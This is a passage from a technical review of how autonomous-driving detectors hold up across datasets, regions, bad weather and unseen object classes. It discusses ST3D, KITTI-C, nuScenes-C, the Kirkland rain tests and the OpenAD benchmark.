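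MAGneT-3D generates its starting positions from the current image, and its boxes spanned 99° on ONCE. It also predicts virtual depth, and removing this step lowered mean AP, averaged over the three unfamiliar datasets, from 12.3 to 8.9. Even the complete detector scored less than half as high on the other datasets as on nuScenes, so the two corrections leave much of the loss in place.

### Images from more than 150 countries

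Most driving datasets come from a few wealthy cities. Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues introduced WildDash 2 in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. The dataset contains 5,032 scenes from public dashcam videos recorded in more than 150 countries. Over 2,000 images come from regions that earlier datasets mostly neglected, such as Africa, the Middle East and Oceania. Zendel and colleagues chose difficult scenes and rated each image for problems such as blur, windscreen reflections and hidden objects.

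A panoptic segmentation network was trained on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of 20,000 labelled street images from around the world. A copy of the network was then trained further on a mixture of Vistas and WildDash 2. The table shows panoptic quality (PQ) in percent.

| Test | Vistas only | With WildDash 2 |
|---|---|---|
| WildDash 2, all classes | 37.6 | 42.2 |
| WildDash 2, broad groups such as "vehicle" | 57.7 | 64.7 |
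| WildDash 2, pickups | 38.1 | 49.2 |
| WildDash 2, images outside normal driving | 17.1 | 21.1 |
| Vistas | 35.1 | 34.1 |

Panoptic quality (PQ) is about 20 points higher for broad groups than for exact classes, so many errors are confusions between similar classes, such as labelling a pickup as a car. These errors often matter less to a planner than labelling an object as road. The images outside normal driving include drone footage, paintings and an indoor volleyball match. A network should mark most of each such image as invalid, but neither version did so reliably.

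Part of the difficulty comes from the cameras. For the network trained on Vistas, panoptic quality (PQ) was 23% lower on blurred images and 29% lower on images taken through dirty or reflective windscreens. Additional training reduced these losses to 16% and 26%.

WildDash 2 shows that training on images from around the world, such as those in Vistas, is not enough to make a network robust. It does not show how much accuracy a network loses from a change of country alone, because each video has its own camera and conditions, and Zendel and colleagues do not report results by region. Dashcam videos also lack reliable depth data, so the dataset is unsuitable for testing 3D box detection.

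### Learning from unlabelled recordings

A company that enters a new city can record many hours of driving there long before anyone labels them. Self-training uses such recordings by turning a detector's own confident boxes into training labels. In *ST3D*, the best-known version for LiDAR, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *ST3D*, proceed as follows:

1. They train a detector on the source data, randomly changing the length, width and height of labelled objects so that it learns to handle different sizes.
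2. The detector draws boxes in the unlabelled target recordings and estimates the IoU of each box with the real object.
3. Boxes with an estimated IoU of at least 0.6 become labels. Training ignores regions with values between 0.25 and 0.6 and treats anything lower as background.
4. The method compares the new labels with those from earlier rounds, keeps the better of two matching boxes and drops boxes that repeatedly fail to reappear.
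5. The detector trains on these labels with increasingly strong random changes to the scenes, and the process repeats.

The table gives car AP for a version of SECOND at an IoU threshold of 0.7. The last column follows from the others.

| Transfer | Before adaptation | ST3D | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo to KITTI | 27.5 | 61.8 | 73.5 | 75% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 17.9 | 54.1 | 73.5 | 65% |
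| Waymo to Lyft | 54.3 | 59.2 | 68.8 | 34% |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 17.2 | 20.2 | 34.9 | 17% |

Much of the gain on KITTI comes from correcting car sizes. Random resizing alone, without any target recordings, raised AP from 27.5 to 54.7. Self-training without resizing reached only 34.8, because the detector kept learning from its own oversized boxes. When Yang and colleagues combined ST3D with the average KITTI car size, AP rose to 73.4 and matched the oracle.

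ST3D helped least when the target scanner was sparser. If a distant car returns too few points for a confident box, it never gets a label. The effect is clearer for smaller objects. *ST3D++* (2021), which describes an improved version, reports that the original ST3D reached an AP of 48.3 for pedestrians and 46.1 for cyclists when adapted from Waymo to KITTI. From Waymo to nuScenes, which has a sparser scanner, it reached only 5.1 and 3.4.

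ST3D's results also depend on which recordings it adapts to. *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports tests of ST3D adapting a detector trained on Waymo to random samples of KITTI. With 10% of the data, AP for easy cars was 77.4 when the sample resembled the full dataset, but as low as 27.9 when it did not. Accuracy on Waymo fell as accuracy on KITTI rose, so a fleet that operates in both regions might need two models.

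The same tests raise doubts about whether the method works without labels. Self-training does not reliably converge on a good result, so researchers choose the training round with the best evaluation score. Computing that score requires labelled target data, although the training does not.

Self-training cannot add a class to a detector. If a new city has auto-rickshaws and the detector has no class for them, a rickshaw that it confidently mislabels as a car becomes a training example for "car", and one that it detects with a low score is treated as background. Adapting a detector to familiar objects in a new place can therefore make it worse at handling unfamiliar ones.

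### Training on several datasets

Combining datasets from many places often fails to improve detectors. *UniFlow* (2025) reports that it is difficult to make a LiDAR detector trained on several datasets outperform one trained on a single dataset, and suggests that inconsistent class definitions are partly to blame. Such inconsistencies can affect thousands of objects. In Vistas, for example, Zendel and colleagues found 2,654 pickups and 4,202 vans labeled as cars.

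UniFlow estimates how each LiDAR point moves between sweeps, a task that needs no class names. Training it on several datasets clearly improved accuracy, both on those datasets and on unfamiliar ones. A wide range of object speeds in the training data mattered more than differences in point density, which had little effect. This supports the explanation that labels are a main obstacle for detectors, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

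Differences in focal length add to the problem for cameras. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, MonoCoP had an AP of 24.0 on KITTI when trained on KITTI alone and 17.3 when trained on KITTI and nuScenes together. Predicting virtual depth raised the joint-training score to 23.2, still slightly below the score from training on KITTI alone.

MonoIA benefited from using two foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on general data. GPT-4o generates text descriptions of how each focal length changes an image, for example by making distant objects look larger, and CLIP converts these descriptions into vectors. MonoIA then adds the vectors to its image features. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the focal length as a plain number instead, AP on KITTI fell from 24.4 to 22.2.

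MonoIA's AP on KITTI rose from 24.4 to 26.5 when nuScenes was added to the training data, and to 28.9 when Waymo was added as well. Part of this increase comes from larger input images. At the original resolution, AP was 25.1 with nuScenes and 26.3 with both datasets added.

These tests show that one camera detector can learn from several datasets, but every dataset used for testing was also used for training. The evidence on performance with unfamiliar cameras comes from the rescaled KITTI images. After training at focal lengths from 700 to 1,300 pixels, MonoIA reached an AP of 17.0 at 1,400 pixels, compared with 11.1 for MonoCoP. The training and test images both showed streets and cars in Karlsruhe, so this result does not measure performance in a new region.

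## Rain, fog, darkness and smoke

Bad weather can impair detection more than a change of dataset does, because it may prevent a sensor from recording an object at all. When Eskandar and colleagues tested Waymo-trained LiDAR detectors on KITTI, the detectors still located most cars, and their main error was in estimating the cars' sizes.

### What each condition does to the sensors

Fog droplets scatter light out of its path. If α is roughly the share of light lost per metre, the contrast of an object at distance *R* in a camera image shrinks by the factor

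e^(−αR)

A laser pulse has to cross the fog twice, so its echo shrinks by

e^(−2αR)

An α of 0.02 per metre corresponds to a visibility of about 150 m. A car 50 m away then keeps 37% of its contrast in the image and 14% of its LiDAR echo. In fog three times as dense, the figures fall to 5% and 0.25%. Which sensor fails first also depends on how weak a signal each can detect.

Fog also reflects part of the pulse back to the sensor. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu et al., 2023), a benchmark for LiDAR under difficult conditions, calculates the echoes from the object and the fog for every point and keeps the stronger one. For example, if a car's echo drops from 100 to 14 and the fog's strongest echo is 20, the sensor records a false point in mid-air instead of a point on the car.

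Other conditions affect the two sensors in different ways:

| Condition | Camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops on the lens blur and bend parts of the view | Drops return false points, and a film of water deflects pulses, so the road loses points |
| Snow | Flakes hide objects, and white ground lowers contrast | Flakes return false points and block what lies behind them |
| Darkness | Image noise grows, and longer exposure blurs moving objects | Little effect, because the sensor supplies its own light |
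| Low sun | Glare saturates pixels, which then hold no detail | Sunlight adds noise in the direction of the sun |
| Smoke and dust | Contrast falls as in fog, often within one dense cloud | The cloud returns points itself, or no echo comes back |

Smoke can look like a solid obstacle or hide a real one. It has the least test evidence of these conditions because the two main benchmarks have no smoke clouds, but it has already led to a recall by the robotaxi company Zoox. US regulators have also investigated how Tesla's camera-based system handles poor visibility.

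### How the simulated tests work

Real recordings of bad weather are scarce, and most come from other cities, vehicles and sensors than the training data. A detector may do badly on them because of these differences rather than the weather. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by adding artificial damage, called corruptions, to existing validation recordings from KITTI and nuScenes, creating KITTI-C and nuScenes-C.

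KITTI-C uses 24 corruptions from a set of 27. Only four of the 27 are weather: snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight. Ten imitate sensor faults, three come from motion, eight alter individual objects, and two misalign the camera and LiDAR.

Dong and colleagues give every corruption five severity levels. In a simple case described in their supplement, the software deletes 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% of the points within a ball inside an object's box. They use physical simulators to add rain, snow and fog to LiDAR data, and visual effects to imitate the same weather in images.

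The overall score averages AP over the five levels *s* of each corruption *c*, then over all corruptions in the set C:

AP_cor = (1/|C|) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s AP_(c,s)

If a detector scores 75, 70, 60, 50 and 40 at the five fog levels, its fog score is the average, 59. If it scores 80 on the original data, fog reduces its score by 26%.

Weather is a small part of the set of corruptions, so the overall average can understate its effect. PV-RCNN, a LiDAR detector, scored 84.4 for cars on the original KITTI data. Its score was 14% lower (72.6) averaged over all corruptions and 22% lower (65.8) averaged over the four weather types.

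Robo3D tests only LiDAR. It has eight corruptions at three levels, including fog, snow and wet ground but not falling rain. Its main measure compares a model's errors with those of a baseline model:

CE = Σ_s (1 − accuracy_s) / Σ_s (1 − baseline accuracy_s)

A value below 100% means fewer errors than the baseline. A second measure, the resilience rate, is the share of a model's original accuracy that it keeps.

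Which detector performs best depends on the dataset. In simulated snow, SECOND made 12% fewer errors than the CenterPoint baseline on KITTI data but 28% more on Waymo data.

Kong and colleagues also tested remedies on a LiDAR segmentation network. Training on scenes that mix regions from different recordings cut its average corruption error by 14%. Much of this reduction came from better accuracy in general, since the resilience rate rose only from 81.9% to 84.7%. Varying the voxel size and training the network to make consistent predictions when points are missing raised the resilience rate to 89.7%.

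Kong and colleagues also use the names KITTI-C and nuScenes-C but apply their own corruptions, so scores under the same name are not always comparable.

### Where fusion helps and where it hurts

The table shows mean AP on the nuScenes-C of Dong and colleagues, averaged over the five levels. TransFusion and BEVFusion use both sensors.

| Condition | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (LiDAR) | TransFusion | BEVFusion |
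|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 41.7 | 59.3 | 66.4 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 62.8 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 65.4 | 66.1 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 53.7 | 54.1 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 55.1 | 64.4 |
| LiDAR loses part of its view | unaffected | 20.8 | 24.6 | 27.2 |
| Faulty correction for the vehicle's motion | unaffected | 11.0 | 9.0 | 27.6 |

In snow, rain and fog, the fused models stayed 7 to 10 points ahead of CenterPoint, even when the images alone were nearly useless.

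In the last two rows, both fused models received perfect images but scored far below BEVFormer, which uses only images, because they relied on LiDAR. A vehicle that detected the fault and switched to BEVFormer would have done better. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu et al., 2023) tested fused models with seven kinds of sensor fault. According to Eskandar and colleagues, it also found a heavy reliance on LiDAR.

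This reliance varies between designs. FUTR3D, a third fused model, kept a mean AP of 31.9 with the faulty motion correction, compared with TransFusion's 9.0. But noise in the images reduced FUTR3D's accuracy by 12.9% on average, and TransFusion's by only 2.5%.

On KITTI-C, fusion did worse than LiDAR alone in bad weather. Focals Conv, which combines camera and LiDAR data, scored 34.8 in snow and 44.6 in fog, while PV-RCNN, which uses only LiDAR, scored 52.4 and 79.5. Focals Conv had scored slightly higher on the original data. Dong and colleagues explain that weather damages both inputs, so a fused model takes in errors from each. When they added random noise to the LiDAR points alone, Focals Conv did better, scoring 82.1 to PV-RCNN's 65.1.

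Dong and colleagues suspect that bad weather degrades detectors less on nuScenes because its training data contains rain. The scoring rules probably contribute too, since nuScenes tolerates larger position errors than KITTI.

### The best results of 2026

*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboDistill, a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data and has the strongest 2026 results on these benchmarks. Its image branch starts from SAM, a general segmentation network. Song and colleagues corrupt driving images, hide patches of them and train the network to reconstruct the clean originals. Later in training, the image branch's class predictions also guide the LiDAR branch, with less weight given to uncertain predictions.

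The scores below are mean AP for nuScenes-C and car AP for KITTI-C.

| Test and version | Original | Snow | Rain | Fog | Sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes-C, cameras only | 53.3 | 51.0 | 50.9 | 51.1 | 52.2 |
| nuScenes-C, LiDAR only | 65.1 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 65.0 |
| nuScenes-C, both | 70.5 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| KITTI-C, both | 88.1 | 85.5 | 86.8 | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| KITTI-C, both, with ordinary SAM | 87.0 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 69.3 | 83.2 |

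The apparent success on simulated weather follows reconstruction training on every corruption type in the benchmark, applied to images from KITTI and nuScenes. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), which describes a similar benchmark for 2D detectors, warns against training on the benchmark's corruptions, because such tests should measure robustness to corruptions that a model has not seen before.

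The last row shows that without the extra training, RoboDistill scores about 27 points lower in snow and 30 points lower in rain on KITTI-C. Some of the gain from this training may come from exposure to driving images in general, but the results provide little evidence about weather effects that the developers did not anticipate.

RoboDistill still depends on LiDAR. When the LiDAR loses part of its view, the version that fuses camera and LiDAR data scores 47.3 on nuScenes-C, below the camera-only version's 53.3 on undamaged images. The large version processes three frames per second on a data-centre graphics card, so a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 m between results.

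### Real rain in Kirkland

Eskandar and colleagues also tested their nine LiDAR detectors on real rain. They trained each one once on clear-weather Waymo recordings and once on rainy recordings from Kirkland, then tested both versions in Kirkland. The scanners in the two places have the same number of beams and the same field of view, so neither can explain a difference in results.

Surprisingly, the versions trained in clear weather did about as well as those trained on rain, or better, with the clearest lead for pedestrians. Neither group did well. PV-RCNN trained on Waymo had an AP of 71.2 for vehicles and 67.7 for pedestrians on Waymo, but 55.5 and 22.2 in Kirkland. The two anchor-free detectors had the highest pedestrian APs, at 30.7 and 29.0, while the best of the others reached 26.6.

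Eskandar and colleagues distinguish two problems that rain could cause for a detector. In a transfer problem, the detector has learned the wrong patterns for rain, and training on rainy examples would correct it. In a discriminability problem, rainy data makes objects hard to tell apart from their surroundings even for a detector trained on it. They conclude that rain is mainly a discriminability problem. Rain removes LiDAR points and adds clutter, and ordinary training cannot recover a pedestrian who returned no points.

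Their error counts fit this explanation. Detectors missed a very large share of the objects in Kirkland, whereas the move from Waymo to KITTI mostly caused false alarms. SPG, an earlier method that fills in missing points, reached a pedestrian AP of 26.4 in Kirkland, about four AP points above PV-RCNN. But SPG was trained on all of Waymo, while Eskandar and colleagues used a fifth of it, so the filled-in points may not account for the whole gain.

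Dataset size is the most serious rival explanation. Kirkland has about 312,000 car labels and 21,000 pedestrian labels for training, while a fifth of Waymo has about 940,000 car labels and 440,000 pedestrian labels. The clear-weather versions were therefore trained on three times as many car labels and about 20 times as many pedestrian labels. Their lead was clearest for pedestrians, as expected if dataset size were the cause.

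One experiment partly addresses the objection. Eskandar and colleagues trained PV-RCNN on both datasets together, which should improve detection in Kirkland if rainy examples help. Its AP there fell slightly, to 54.2 for vehicles and 21.3 for pedestrians. The vehicle result is fair evidence because Kirkland supplied about a quarter of the vehicle labels, but it supplied less than 5% of the pedestrian labels, too few to make much difference. A better test would reduce the Waymo dataset to the size of Kirkland's and compare the two again.

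Labeling errors could also contribute to the drop, since an annotator may misplace or omit a pedestrian's box where rain has removed most of the LiDAR points. Such errors would weaken training on Kirkland and lower even a perfect detector's test score. Eskandar and colleagues do not measure this effect. Kirkland's pedestrians may also be farther away or more often hidden than Waymo's, and without clear-weather recordings from the same streets, nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to rain.

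The experiment shows that collecting a modest amount of rainy data is not a reliable remedy. Eskandar and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vattem, Sebastian and Lukic, which similarly found that plentiful clear-weather data worked better than a mixture of clear and bad weather. Lost information remains plausible as the main cause for vehicles, but this is unproven for pedestrians.

### Removing rain from the training data

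For cameras, *DriveFlow* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test within nuScenes. It removed all rainy scenes from the training set but kept the few night scenes. It then trained the detector BEVDet4D on this reduced set and tested it on real rain and real night scenes.

DriveFlow makes extra training images by using an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3, to turn daytime scenes into snowy ones. It preserves fine detail inside the labelled objects so that the original 3D boxes still fit. In the background, it changes the broad appearance but keeps the fine structure. Lin and colleagues added 3,000 snowy images and no rainy or dark ones.

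The table compares the real tests with some of their simulated ones. Scores are mean AP for nuScenes and car AP at the mildest level for KITTI. The simulated tests again use different versions of nuScenes-C and KITTI-C.

| Test | Detector | Without DriveFlow | With snowy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rain, nuScenes | BEVDet4D | 32.4 | 33.7 |
| Real night, nuScenes | BEVDet4D | 19.4 | 22.0 |
| Simulated snow, nuScenes | BEVFormer-tiny | 10.8 | 12.6 |
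| Simulated fog, nuScenes | BEVFormer-tiny | 22.0 | 24.5 |
| Simulated snow, KITTI | MonoGround | 34.4 | 43.4 |
| Simulated fog, KITTI | MonoGround | 14.2 | 41.2 |

Training on snowy images improved detection in real rain and darkness, so the benefit extends beyond the simulated effect. But the gain was 1.3 points in real rain, compared with 27 in simulated fog on KITTI, partly because the detectors and scoring rules differ. Lin and colleagues don't report a score for BEVDet4D trained with the rainy scenes included, so it is unclear how much leaving them out lowered performance.

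### Do simulated results predict real ones?

Dong and colleagues say they checked their weather simulations against real recordings and found that the models performed consistently on both. They also chose simulators that earlier work had shown to approximate real LiDAR data well. This supports using the benchmarks to find weaknesses, but not to predict how well a model will perform in real weather.

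The loss of accuracy in rain varies widely. In simulated rain, CenterPoint lost 5% of its accuracy on nuScenes-C, and PV-RCNN lost 39% on KITTI-C. Between Waymo data and data from rainy Kirkland, PV-RCNN's accuracy fell by 22% for vehicles and 67% for pedestrians, although the change of city contributed to both drops.

Rankings might still carry over even if the losses do not. Four LiDAR detectors appear both in the KITTI-C results and in the Kirkland experiment, which allows a rough check:

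| Detector | Car AP, simulated rain (KITTI-C) | Vehicle AP, real rain (Kirkland) |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 52.6 | 46.0 |
| PV-RCNN | 51.6 | 54.3 |
| PointRCNN | 51.3 | 19.2 |
| PointPillars | 36.2 | 46.8 |

PointPillars was clearly last in simulated rain but second in real rain, and PointRCNN dropped from close to the top to last. The comparison is imperfect because the detectors tested in simulated rain were trained on KITTI and those tested in real rain were trained on Waymo. PointRCNN also did poorly in other transfers from Waymo, so rain is probably not its main problem. Still, anyone who chose a detector for Kirkland by its KITTI-C rain score would have missed a better one.

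One reason to expect such gaps is that the severity levels do not correspond to physical units such as snowfall or visibility, as Song and colleagues point out. "Level 3 snow" may therefore be much heavier in the images than in the LiDAR data, which would exaggerate LiDAR's advantage. Some effects also look too mild. BEVFormer scored the same in simulated strong sunlight as on the original images, even though real glare can blind a camera.

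Real weather also combines effects that the benchmarks mostly apply one at a time. A storm at night brings darkness, a wet road and drops on the lens. Dong and colleagues tested one combination by adding noise to the images and the LiDAR points at once. Focals Conv, which had performed well with either kind of noise alone, then did worse than LiDAR-only detectors.

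## Unseen classes and novel environments tested together

A vehicle can encounter an unfamiliar object in an unfamiliar environment, such as a sofa on a foggy road in a country where the vehicle has never driven. Most tests change only the object or only the environment. Anomaly benchmarks mostly place unfamiliar objects on roads that resemble the training data, and cross-dataset tests evaluate only cars, pedestrians and other listed classes. A model can pass both kinds of test and still fail when the object and the environment are both unfamiliar.

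For example, a detector that flags out-of-distribution (OOD) scores above 0.4 will give false alarms if fog raises the score of ordinary road from 0.2 to 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.65 stops these false alarms, but the detector then misses a sofa that scores 0.6. In a fog test without unusual objects, the higher threshold would look like an improvement.

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) uses VISTA, a simulator that reuses recorded drives, to measure how several changes together affect driving. The networks it tests turn camera images directly into steering and throttle, without drawing boxes around objects. One of them, which uses features from the general image network BLIP-2, completed every drive under its training conditions, which were a rural road on a dry summer day with cars as the other road users. Its success rate was 97.3% with animals instead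 of cars, 60.6% on urban roads, and 63.6% with both changes. At night it was 92.1% on rural roads and 84.8% on urban roads, so the network did better on urban roads at night than by day.

Other combinations were much worse than a single change. Averaged over networks, changing from day to night cut success by 31%, and changing both from day to night and from spring to summer cut it by 81%. The two averages probably come from differently trained networks, so the gap between them is only approximate. These networks also drove in a simulator and were not detectors tested on real roads. Still, the results for single changes were a poor predictor of those for combined changes.

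### Four combinations of class and place

A joint test sorts every labelled object by whether its class was in the detector's training labels and whether its scene comes from the training dataset. For a detector trained on nuScenes, the four combinations look like this:

| | Familiar dataset | Unfamiliar dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Seen class | A car in Boston, recorded for nuScenes | A car in China, recorded for ONCE |
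| Unseen class | A sofa in Boston, recorded for nuScenes | A sofa in China, recorded for ONCE |

Comparing the car in Boston with the car in China measures the effect of the environment, and comparing the car with the sofa in Boston measures the effect of the class. The result for the sofa in China shows whether the two performance losses add up, partly overlap or make each other worse.

*OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a 3D detection benchmark that tests unseen classes and novel environments together. Each of its 2,000 scenes, drawn from five datasets, contains at least one unusual object that the original annotators had not labelled. Xia and colleagues added boxes for 6,597 such objects and kept the 13,164 existing boxes, for a total of 19,761. The unusual objects fall into 206 categories. Some are odd forms of common things, such as a car with its door open or a bicycle hanging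 from the back of a car. Others are rare in any form, such as an open manhole, a cement block or tangled wires on the ground.

To find these scenes, a language model that accepts images flagged objects on the road that had no bounding box and might affect driving. People checked these and drew 2D boxes. LiDAR clustering then generated candidate 3D boxes, and people corrected them and drew the rest by hand. Starting from images instead of LiDAR makes it possible to include cables and nails close to the road surface. The language model also named each object and marked whether each dataset's class list covered it. It was right about 90% of the time before human correction, but did poorly on open manholes and fallen wires.

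Xia and colleagues count the seen and unseen objects separately for each of the five training datasets:

| Training dataset | Scenes in OpenAD | Seen objects | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 250 | 18,220 | 1,541 |
| KITTI | 309 | 9,596 | 10,165 |
| nuScenes | 134 | 14,739 | 5,022 |
| ONCE | 1,057 | 10,706 | 9,055 |
| Waymo | 250 | 12,557 | 7,204 |

More than half the objects belong to unseen classes for a detector trained on KITTI, but only 8% do for one trained on Argoverse 2, which has a much longer class list. Objects from these classes may still have appeared, unlabelled, in the training recordings.

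OpenAD has exactly as many scenes from each of KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE as CODA does, so three quarters of OpenAD's scenes probably come from CODA. If so, OpenAD also has CODA's bias towards objects that an earlier detector had missed.

### Matching a box by place and name

OpenAD counts a predicted box as correct only if both its position and its label are close enough to the true ones. The distance between the box centres must be within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 m, the same thresholds as in nuScenes. CLIP converts the predicted and true labels into text vectors, and their cosine similarity must reach 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. AP and AR are averages over all 12 combinations of distance and similarity thresholds.

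Suppose a detector places a box 0.8 m from the centre of a sofa and calls it "couch", which has a similarity of 0.95 to "sofa". The box meets three position limits and all three name limits, so it counts in 9 of the 12 combinations. If the detector calls it "furniture", with a similarity of 0.75, the box counts in 6.

Xia and colleagues report recall for the four combinations of class and place at the strictest name limit, 0.9. At that limit, "couch" would still count at three of the four distances, but "furniture" would not count at any.

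### The four recalls

The table gives average recall in percent. All the models in it were trained on nuScenes. OpenAD-Y and OpenAD-G are open-world baselines that Xia and colleagues built from two existing image detectors, YOLO-World and GenerateU. The image detector draws and labels 2D boxes, and a small converter estimates depth and turns each one into a 3D box. The converter was trained only on the ten nuScenes classes.

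| Model | Sensors | Seen, nuScenes | Unseen, nuScenes | Seen, elsewhere | Unseen, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseBEV (VoVNet) | Cameras | 61.4 | 0 | 7.1 | 0.01 |
| BEVFormer v2 | Cameras | 56.6 | 0 | 27.2 | 0.08 |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 44.2 | 0 | 11.4 | 0.04 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 59.9 | 0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| Find n' Propagate | LiDAR | 18.5 | 10.8 | 23.4 | 7.5 |
| OpenAD-G | Both | 14.5 | 11.2 | 26.5 | 17.0 |
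| OpenAD-Y | Both | 30.0 | 12.7 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| OpenAD-Y with BEVFusion | Both | 62.7 | 12.1 | 35.6 | 13.6 |

BEVFusion loses two thirds of its recall on seen classes when tested outside nuScenes, and SparseBEV loses 88%. OpenAD-Y finds only half as many objects from seen classes as BEVFusion does on nuScenes, but it loses just 14% of its recall elsewhere. Its image detector was trained on far more varied images than any driving dataset contains.

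Detectors that draw 2D boxes also transfer better. The six closed-set 2D detectors that Xia and colleagues trained on nuScenes lost 16% to 42% of their recall on seen classes, while all the closed-set 3D detectors lost more than half. The two groups have different position limits, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of the loss occurs when a detector places an object in 3D. LiDAR helps the open-world baselines with this step. Without it, OpenAD-G's recall on unseen classes outside nuScenes falls from 17.0% to 3.7%.

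The open-world models also make it possible to check how the two losses combine. If each change cut recall by a fixed factor, recall for unseen classes elsewhere would be

R(unseen, elsewhere) = R(unseen, nuScenes) × R(seen, elsewhere) / R(seen, nuScenes)

This predicts 13.7% for Find n' Propagate, 20.3% for OpenAD-G and 11.0% for OpenAD-Y. The first two scored lower than predicted, at 7.5% and 17.0%, and OpenAD-Y scored higher, at 14.2%. The prediction is uncertain because only 134 scenes come from nuScenes. Those scenes contain about 340 unseen objects if such objects are spread evenly across the dataset, and they are not the same kinds of object as in the other 1,866 scenes. A better test would put identical objects in both sets of scenes.

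In 2024, Xia and colleagues reported that OpenAD-Y, using a ready-made depth network, had a recall for unseen classes of 13.8% in nuScenes scenes and 9.8% outside nuScenes. The final version trains its own depth network. Outside nuScenes, its recall rose to 14.2% for unseen classes but fell from 31.3% to 25.9% for seen classes.

### Combining two detectors

OpenAD-Y and BEVFusion have complementary strengths, so Xia and colleagues merged their boxes. They removed a box only if both its position and its name were similar to those of a higher-scoring box. The merged output keeps BEVFusion's recall on familiar objects and nearly all of OpenAD-Y's recall on unseen ones.

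For seen classes outside nuScenes, the combination reaches 35.6%, more than either model alone. If merging removed no correct boxes, the two models' detections overlapped on only about 11% of these objects (25.9 + 20.6 − 35.6), so they mostly detected different cars and pedestrians.

The benefit is much smaller in AP, which penalizes false alarms. Overall AP rose only from 15.6 for BEVFusion to 16.2 for the combination, while AR rose from 33.5 to 47.1. OpenAD accepts up to 300 boxes per scene, although a scene has only about ten labelled objects. Xia and colleagues found that open-world models often draw boxes around irrelevant things, such as the sky, or draw several boxes around parts of one object.

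Xia and colleagues raised OpenAD-G's AP from 15.1 to 19.4 and its AR from 34.5 to 38.1 by adding Waymo and KITTI to the converter's training data. But 559 of the test scenes come from those two datasets, so part of the gain may be due to the training data being more similar to the test data.

### What a recall of zero means

BEVFusion's zeros follow from its class list. It can output only ten names, and none reaches a similarity of 0.9 with "cement block", so its recall on cement blocks would be zero even if it drew a perfect box around every one.

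The zeros therefore do not distinguish a cement block the detector reported as a barrier from one it missed. A vehicle would probably stop for the "barrier" and might drive into the missed block. Both errors are likely, because the closed-set detectors tested on CODA placed boxes on some objects of novel classes when class labels were ignored, but missed most.

OpenAD checks position and name independently, so it could distinguish objects that a detector misses from objects it finds but misnames. Recall by position alone for unseen objects would show how often a closed-set detector leaves an obstacle without any box. Xia and colleagues do not report this measure, so their results show that closed-set detectors cannot name new objects, which was already clear from the detectors' design, but not how often the detectors find them.

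OpenAD-Y probably had the right name in advance for most of its "unseen" objects. It uses YOLO-World, which searches only for names it is given, and Xia and colleagues gave it the common classes of all five datasets, along with "object that affects traffic" and "others". Of the 5,022 objects that are unseen for nuScenes, at least 3,481 (5,022 − 1,541) belong to classes on the Argoverse 2 list. OpenAD-G uses GenerateU, which generates its own names, so its recalls of 11.2% and 17.0% are better evidence about detecting objects that nobody anticipated.

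### Rankings outside nuScenes

Of the 13 closed-set 3D detectors, SparseBEV with the VoVNet image network has the highest recall on familiar object classes in nuScenes scenes but the lowest on the same classes elsewhere. BEVFormer v2 ranks fourth in nuScenes scenes and first elsewhere.

Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse. For the 13 detectors it is −0.05, so a detector's rank in nuScenes scenes does not help predict its rank elsewhere. Much of the mismatch is due to the two versions of SparseBEV, which are first and second in nuScenes scenes and the last two elsewhere. Without them the correlation is 0.57, so nuScenes results are somewhat useful for choosing among the other 11.

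Larger image networks did not reliably help. Replacing ResNet50 with VoVNet in BEVStereo, another camera detector, raised recall on seen classes in nuScenes scenes from 36.7% to 51.7% but lowered it elsewhere from 16.2% to 13.1%. Xia and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. In BEVFormer, a larger network raised both figures, though the second rose only from 15.9% to 16.6%.

OpenAD's "elsewhere" mostly means other regions and sensors. Only 65 scenes are rainy and 212 are at night, and Xia and colleagues do not report results for them separately. *ClimaOoD* (2025), a set of synthetic images with unusual objects in various kinds of weather, partly fills this gap for anomaly segmentation. All four models tested did worse in bad weather than in clear conditions, and the largest losses were in tunnels and at night, where AP fell by 3 to 5 points. On city streets, the AUROC of one model, RPL,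 fell only from 98.1% to 97.8%. These losses are small compared with those in OpenAD, but the weather is artificial and the models do not have to place anything in 3D.

### Monitors for whole images

A vehicle can check whether the entire camera image resembles the training data instead of finding each unfamiliar object. This input monitor runs beside the detector and could make the vehicle slow down or request help, but it does not show where in the image the problem is.

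Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, built monitors from four general image networks, including CLIP and Grounding DINO. The network turns each training image into one feature vector **f**, and a second model learns how densely these vectors fill the feature space. One option is a mixture of *K* bell-shaped distributions with weights π_k, centres μ_k and spreads Σ_k:

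p(**f**) = Σ_k π_k N(**f** | μ_k, Σ_k)

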